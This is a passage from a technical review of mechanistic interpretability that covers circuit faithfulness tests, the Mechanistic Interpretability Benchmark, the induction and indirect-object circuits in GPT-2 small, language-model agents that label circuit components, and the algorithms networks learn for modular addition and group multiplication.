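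Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backup heads cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen by a different ranking cut it to 0.18, but ablating those heads matched the effect of ablating the known backups much less closely. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right heads.

Layer normalisation can cause self-repair, as backup heads do. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, the surviving contributions grow in proportion. Gong and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda (2024) with identifying this source. It seems to be a minor one in the IOI case, because when Gong and colleagues fixed the divisor at its original value, the backups kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effects.

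Another way to limit self-repair is to hold some later components at their original values during the ablation. With ordinary patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which ranks the two groups in the wrong order. When they averaged over many choices of components to hold fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. But when they searched for circuits, holding every eligible component fixed made the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

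### Controls and stricter tests

Self-repair makes a circuit look less necessary than it is, but general damage can make it look more necessary, because ablating a tenth of a model will probably hurt most tasks, whichever tenth it is. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set on five of six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, the difference was small, even though largely the same components had been identified across prompts.

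A random control doesn't show that the damage is specific to the task. To measure this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task of interest. In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but after the subtraction its score was negative on three of the five, because many of the same heads ranked highly whatever the task.

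The search method can also affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and blocks, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostics and matched baselines, so researchers can compare methods without building everything themselves.

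In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a more demanding test that requires a hypothesis about what the parts of the circuit represent as well as a list of the parts. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a node that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If that is all the node does, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for another should leave the output unchanged. If the node actually detects multiples of four, replacing its activation for 8 with its activation for 6 could change the output and expose the mistake. An ordinary faithfulness test would not expose it, because the node would be in the circuit either way.

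Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits, inside and outside the circuit, and treats each path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. A vague hypothesis permits fewer replacements, which makes the test easier to pass, so a good result means little unless the hypothesis was specific.

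Makou and colleagues say that many published circuits fail tests that require a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Their evidence includes statistical tests by Shi and colleagues (2024).

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Ideally, researchers would compare a circuit with one known to be correct, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, therefore relies mainly on faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrants rank the components or edges of four language models on tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. The benchmark builds circuits of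 different sizes from each ranking, from the top 0.1 per cent to the top 50 per cent. It measures each circuit's faithfulness on private test data by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from altered prompts.

It summarises the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Outperforming the full model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. Arad and colleagues consider CMD more useful for explaining how the model works.

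By November 2025, the best methods had CMD scores between 0.01 and 0.03 on IOI in all four models, against about 0.7 for random rankings, which left little room for improvement. On the harder science questions, the best CMD score in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. Averaging the rankings of several methods gave the strongest CPR results. Another team got strong CMD results partly by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported in their study of neuron circuits that RelP had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two.

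The benchmark also includes a model whose circuit is known by construction, and methods can rank differently on it. A version of EAP that uses averages recovered the known circuit better than a version of EAP-IG did, scoring 0.78 against 0.71. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, the EAP version's CMD was about ten times higher (0.29 against 0.03, where lower is better). A method that is better at finding the right components can apparently be worse at reproducing a model's behaviour, although the two tests also involve different networks.

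Arora, Acharya and colleagues (September 2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reported first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a score for every component. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, largely ablates the components whose scores are too low for a circuit of that size, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. A single run therefore produces a ranking that works for circuits of any size.

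An average of 5.6 also means that the circuits typically favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka circuits with those from their own method on the public test data, using whole components instead of edges. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their circuits and 1.0 for the Matryoshka circuits, out of a possible 12. The Matryoshka method reached high faithfulness with smaller circuits, so overshooting doesn't fully explain its lead. But first place on CPR is weak evidence that its circuits behave like the models they came from.

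Both summaries also give most of their weight to large circuits. The step from half the components to all of them makes up half the scale, so a random ranking that recovers nothing until that step still gets a CPR of about 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings for subject–verb agreement. One recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovered nothing until it included about 1 per cent of the components, then overshot. The second scored slightly better on both CPR and CMD. When the researchers spaced circuit sizes logarithmically and gave no credit above 1, the first scored 0.76 and the second 0.59. This comparison is more useful to anyone who wants a circuit small enough to explain.

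### Circuits with guarantees

All of these scores come from samples of prompts and particular replacement values. Two projects from 2026 try to prove something broader. One, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that can prove limits on a network's output across a range of inputs. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, or for every replacement value within a continuous range. A guarantee over replacement values addresses part of the problem that Miller and colleagues identified, though only within the chosen range. The experiments cover vision models, so they don't show whether the approach would work for large language models.

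*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search is stable. Its method combines results from many randomly thinned versions of the dataset and abstains on components where the evidence is unclear. The resulting circuit provably stays the same if someone makes up to a set number of changes to the dataset. This guarantee is useful because repeated searches can disagree, as Makou and colleagues found when they ran ACDC several times on similar data. The paper also reports experiments in which its circuits were smaller and preserved more of the behaviour than uncertified ones. The proof covers only stability, so a search could still return the same incomplete circuit every time.

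If an IOI circuit scores close to 1 on a faithfulness test, its heads are enough, on average, to choose the right name with the prompts and ablation used in that test. The score would be just as high if the circuit combined separate mechanisms for different prompts, which Rai and colleagues showed can happen, or if several algorithms fitted the same heads equally well. It also doesn't show whether a particular head finds the repeated name, suppresses it or copies the other one to the output.

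## Saying what each part does

Researchers assign a role to a component by looking at where it gets its information, how its output affects the model's scores, and what changes when they interfere with it. Any one of these can mislead, so careful studies combine them.

An attention head does two separate things, as Elhage and colleagues showed. Its query and key matrices determine where it attends: each position produces a query and a key, and a position gives most weight to the earlier positions whose keys match its query. Its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The head's output at position i is

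output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W x(j), summed over positions j up to i,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention weight, and W is the product of the value and output matrices. A researcher can plot A for a few sentences and often see at once that a head attends to, say, the previous word. But a large weight doesn't guarantee that the head moves much information. When nothing in the text matches, a head often attends to the first token by default and copies very little from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the size of the vector that the head moves.

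Researchers multiply a component's output by the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, to see which tokens' logits the component directly raises or lowers. This technique, the logit lens, works for heads, MLP blocks and single neurons. It misses anything a component writes for later components to use, and it can make a component look important when ablating it changes little. Patching tests whether the component matters, and path patching also shows which later component its effect passes through.

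### Induction heads

The induction head is the simplest well-tested example of a role. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the text.

This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "sat". Its value and output matrices then raise the logit of "sat".

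If this account is right, a one-layer transformer cannot have induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to supply the record. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the attention layer so that each position's key could include some of the previous position's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models learned to make much better use of earlier text. Without the change they did not, and deeper models learned to do so later in training.

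In ordinary text, a head might favour "sat" after "cat" only because the words often appear together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues ruled this out by testing the heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where such statistics are useless. The heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues used this test to define induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must raise that token's logit. The definition specifies the input, the attention pattern and the effect, so anyone can check whether a head meets it.

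Whether these heads matter to the model is a separate question. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the improvement disappeared when they ablated the induction heads. They did no ablations on their largest models, so their evidence there was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models larger than those small ones, on a task where the models had to learn the pattern of synthetic token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads at random had little effect.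 This is good causal evidence for this task, though predicting such sequences is close to what induction heads do by definition.

### The indirect-object circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows how researchers assign roles when many heads work together. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm is enough for the task:

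1. Find the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching with altered sentences that contained three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference most (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). At the final "to", these heads attended mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured it.

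To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vector for a name early in the model and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then projected the result onto the vocabulary. For all three heads, which the researchers called name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

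The search also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against the right answer. These negative name movers attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. The researchers hadn't expected this and could only speculate about the reason. One possibility is that these heads limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

Since name movers will copy either name, something must direct them to "Mary". Their queries determine where they attend, so the researchers looked for heads that affect those queries and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These attend from the final "to" to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The researchers called these four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they suppress attention to the subject.

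The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name information was original, unrelated or reversed, and the position information was original or reversed. The results approximately fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T,

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both brought the logit difference to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

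The position information comes from heads acting at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", using output from previous-token heads. An induction head would normally use this to predict "went", but here its output indicates the position of the earlier name. The researchers patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with the positions altered. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8 per cent of that drop.

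The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and signals the repetition |
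| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Helps to make up for missing name movers |

The labels fit some heads better than others. On repeated random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

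The researchers found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers to check for missed copies and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then listed the eight heads outside the other classes that had the largest direct effects after the ablation. Four of these behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". The eight heads don't all perform the same operation, so "backup name mover" describes what happened after an ablation.

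The circuit's scores are better evidence for the choice of heads than for their labels. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, which scored 87 per cent. Each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1 per cent of the logit difference in some test. Removing whole classes of heads changed the circuit and the full model in similar ways, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so the labels did not help identify what was missing. The roles were useful for finding inputs that mislead the model. Mentioning Mary a second time raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while the rate with a third "John" was 0.4 per cent.

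The researchers also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although ablating every block after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1. They could not say exactly what the position signal encodes, but they suspected it was the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the output of an attention layer that contains one of the induction heads, then ablated the learned features one at a time. Three features mattered, and all of them responded to a repeated word according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and". To test this without the autoencoder, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the subject, but kept the subject's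 first occurrence on the same side of "and". About 93 per cent of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43 per cent remained. The original label, "position signal", was right about the function but too vague to predict either result.

### The greater-than circuit

Roles for MLP blocks are harder to establish because a block has no attention pattern to plot. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) assigned roles to some MLP blocks in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the original study of the Greater-Than task. When the start year is 1732, GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to end years with two-digit endings above 32. Their circuit, made of a few attention heads and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11, kept 89.5 per cent of this behaviour.

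The heads attend to the start year, and projecting their output onto the vocabulary shows that they raise "32" more than any other token. They evidently bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the years after it, and block 11 raises roughly the next 50 years. Block 8 mainly supplies input to the later blocks. Projection is misleading for this block, because its output also points to the start year and shows no preference for later ones. Patching its direct effect on the logits lowered performance by 14 per cent, but patching its effect through the later blocks lowered it by 39 per cent.

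Each neuron in block 10 raises some years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and the input changes only the pattern's strength. No single neuron computes "greater than", but adding up the ten most important ones gives a rough version of the right answer, so the label fits only the block as a whole.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the heads' outputs lie in order of start year when plotted in two dimensions. Ablating those dimensions hardly changed performance, which suggests that the blocks don't compare years by their place in this order. The circuit also raises the probability of later years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where earlier years are correct. It is therefore safer to describe the circuit as raising the probability of years after the one in the prompt than as comparing two numbers.

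### Giving the job to language-model agents

Assigning roles by hand takes expert time, and the work is mostly running standard tests and revising guesses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They supplied the components of six circuits from earlier studies, including the IOI and greater-than circuits, and 20 prompts per task. The agent could inspect attention patterns, project outputs onto the vocabulary and patch activations. It formed several hypotheses about each component and chose experiments to decide between them, making an average of 14 tool calls per component.

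For comparison, the researchers put a fixed set of results into a single prompt and asked the same model to describe the component. Another model then matched each description to one of the published roles. Both systems came fairly close to the human accounts, but the agent did no better overall than the single prompt. Only the agent could test its ideas on new sentences, and the comparison didn't score this.

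Agreement with a published study may also come from the model's memory of it. When the researchers simply asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed heads by layer and number and gave their roles, although it wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token class. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task. To see how much it relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled values. Accuracy barely changed until about 70 per cent of the mixture was shuffled, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall, but before that point the model may have either recalled the answer or picked out the real pattern through the noise.

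For their main test in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers instead of famous circuits. Other researchers had built these transformers from known programs, then retrained them to make the weights more natural while keeping each component's assigned job. In one, an MLP block marks every "x" in a sequence, and an attention head computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far. Khan and colleagues labelled each of the 163 components in the 84 circuits with a sentence and one of five tags: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner.

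Their agent examines a component, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test it. If the test fails, the agent revises its proposal, up to a limit of three. Four models gave these results:

| Model | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Whole task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
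| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components are mappers, and a system that always answered "mapper" would score 44 per cent. Description quality is a stricter measure. Two judge models rated each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower rating.

Most failures came during validation. Human raters examined 17 components and found that the first three models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, but the tests were weaker. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. For example, one agent proposed that an MLP block detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but didn't plan to test whether the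 block used earlier tokens. The block actually checked each token against a list of keywords.

A correct description doesn't show that the agent tested it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the whole task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. Such guesses can work well on tidy algorithmic tasks, but there is less reason to trust them on a circuit whose function nobody knows.

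The researchers also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Some heads seemed to favour the answer when projected onto the vocabulary but had little effect when ablated. According to human raters, Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it treated those projections as proof of a causal role. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But these errors are a good reason to check an agent's intervention results before accepting its labels.

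### What a role label leaves out

Labels from human experts can be doubtful too. An earlier study of the IOI task in the model Pythia-160M had called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that their agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. They then checked 150 passages from a large text collection, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. That is often enough to suggest a real tendency, but readers of the label would probably expect a much higher figure.

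The same researchers proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swap the query and key weights, which control where the heads attend, separately from the value and output weights, which control what they copy. The distance between heads a and b is

distance(a, b) = ½ (√JSD(attention swap) + √JSD(copying swap)),

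where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the predictions change. If d is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and e is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(e − d) / max(d, e).

A score near 1 means the head is far more interchangeable with heads in its own group than with those in any other, and a score near 0 means it fits its own group and another about equally well.

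On five circuits, the human groups from published studies averaged between 0.02 and 0.21. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07. The human groups therefore reflect something real, but the boundaries between them are weak. The test also does not check the wording of labels, so a group of interchangeable heads could still have the wrong description. Because the researchers ran the swaps only on prompts for the task, two heads that pass may behave quite differently on other text.

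Many heads do have other roles. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten learned features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different jobs. This estimate depends on human judgment and on the quality of the autoencoders, so the researchers checked one case without autoencoders. Head 10.2, one of the IOI backups, also copies digits in text such as "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8" and helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Ablating it harmed performance on each of these tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

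Olsson and colleagues found similar variety among induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another completed lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3" by attending to earlier lines of the same type, even when none of the words were the same. Both behaviors resemble copying, but one would not predict them from the random-token test that defines induction heads.

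Two heads can also share a label but act under different conditions. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. Kissane and colleagues took passages that repeated at least two tokens in a row and changed one of those tokens, so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Head 5.1 needs a longer match, so knowing that it is an induction head isn't enough to predict what it will do after a single repeated token.

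A useful label includes the conditions it was tested under. For head 10.2, "backup name mover" is too broad. The evidence supports something closer to "on indirect object identification sentences, attends about equally to both names and copies both, and matters more when the main name movers are missing".

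## Deriving the exact algorithm from the weights

The roles in the indirect-object circuit approximately describe what individual heads do. For a small network trained on one mathematical task, researchers can sometimes write a formula for the whole computation. The best-known case is addition modulo a prime p, where totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed learning "grokking".

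### Addition as rotation

The network turns each number into a point on a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets the spacing of the points. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), so adding two numbers means adding two angles. The attention heads and the MLP block do this with two standard identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

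The final matrices combine these values into a score for every possible answer c. Apart from a constant that multiplies each term, the formula is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the network's frequencies k.

With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and the single frequency k = 1, the right answer, c = 1, scores cos(2π · 7/7) = 1, the highest possible. For c = 2, the score is cos(2π · 6/7), or about 0.62, and c = 0 scores the same. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, widens the gap. The right answer now scores 2 and its two neighbours score 0.40.

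Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers at any one frequency score 0.998, so one circle barely separates them from the correct answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network performs the same addition on several circles at once. Answers that nearly tie on one circle are usually further apart on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

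They first saw these frequencies in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves, and when they applied one to the matrix that turns numbers into vectors, only six frequencies had any noticeable strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The map from neurons to answer scores was even cleaner, as ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it to within 0.55 per cent of its size.

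The activations matched too. Along each of the ten directions that this map uses, the neurons' activity was close to a multiple of cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of its variance. Most neurons also worked at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance.

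Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the formula seems to leave out mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

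The account is least exact about the multiplication inside the MLP block, where the researchers fitted formulas to the neurons' activations rather than deriving the products from the weights. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) instead constructs the weights of a related network that adds modulo p, using an explicit formula made of cosines, and reports that ordinary training produces the same solution. A network built with this formula can be made as accurate as desired by widening it.

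Knowing the formula also let Nanda and colleagues study what happened during the delay in learning. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low and jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. But the measures require the finished network's frequencies, so they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the analysis of two-layer networks to how training produces the final solution.

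### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found that very similar networks use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they replaced the learned attention weights with constants. These networks still placed numbers on circles, but they took the midpoint of the two points and worked out the answer from its direction. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the possible midpoints fall into slices of the disc. For one circle, its formula is

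score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums equal 1 modulo 7. The right answer still scores highest, but by less when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Using several circles compensates for this. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

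When the researchers kept one circle at a time in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A wrong formula can evidently fit quite well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and fitted the other formula to them, which explained 81 per cent of the variance in both cases. A more useful test is whether the right answer's score changes with a − b, since the Clock formula predicts that it won't.

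Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by blending learned attention with constant attention. Networks with more learned attention were more likely to use the Clock, and wider networks switched to it only with a larger share of learned attention. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether they placed numbers on circles. The researchers left the others for future study.

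### Rival readings of group multiplication

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or shuffles, that one can combine and undo. For example, five items can be shuffled in 120 ways, and a network can learn to take two of these shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two research teams trained the same kind of small network on this task and reached different conclusions about how the network works.

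Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every shuffle in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network scores each answer c by

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the combined shuffle, because the three matrices then cancel out. For rotations of a circle, the formula gives 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing the product ρ(a)ρ(b) for the more important one from the neurons' activity raised the loss from nearly 0 to 7.55. Networks that started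 from different random weights learned different sets of representations, which the researchers took as evidence that the general method recurs but the details vary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found neurons that test simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves a particular item to a target place. The first shuffle moves the item to one of five intermediate places and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which. The second shuffle moves whatever is in one of those places to the target, and contributes the opposite of that place's value. The contributions cancel exactly when the combined shuffle makes the move. The shuffles that pass one test form a coset, and enough of these tests identify the combined shuffle. The paper found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices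 are single numbers.

This account predicts that the network should improve if the absolute value replaces its activation function. A neuron normally outputs zero when its total is zero or negative, so the network needs extra neurons to tell the two apart. With the absolute value, each neuron would detect any total other than zero. When the researchers made this change, accuracy rose to 100 per cent and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Chughtai and colleagues' account does not predict this improvement. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits an explanation based on cosets equally well, since the number of cosets that two shuffles share is related to the trace.

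*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reported both patterns in every network examined. The researchers concluded that each team had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices of a representation also shuffle a small set of vectors. For the most common large representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors, and a complete circuit needs all 25 pairs. A neuron's weights therefore come from a representation, but they are the same for every shuffle that sends one of these vectors to the same place, which produces the cosets.

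The account also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the coset work as refuting the claim that networks generally use representations. That description seems too strong, because Wu and colleagues found both patterns together.

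Interventions had not settled the dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, the results pointed in the same direction as before, so Wu and colleagues needed a test that a partial explanation would fail.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

They used compact proofs, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A proof in this sense is a computation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a particular network. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes the most computation and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow shortcuts. For example, if the order of the inputs makes no difference, checking one order is enough. Researchers score the explanation by how many operations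 the proof takes and how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses simplicity and accuracy together.

Wu and colleagues start by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, they calculate a lower limit m on the lead that the right answer has over its closest rival. They then calculate an upper limit d on how much of that lead the real network could lose by deviating from the ideal. The real network must be right whenever

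m > d.

Suppose m is 5. If d is 3, the network's answer is certain to be right. If d is 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs the proof counts as correct.

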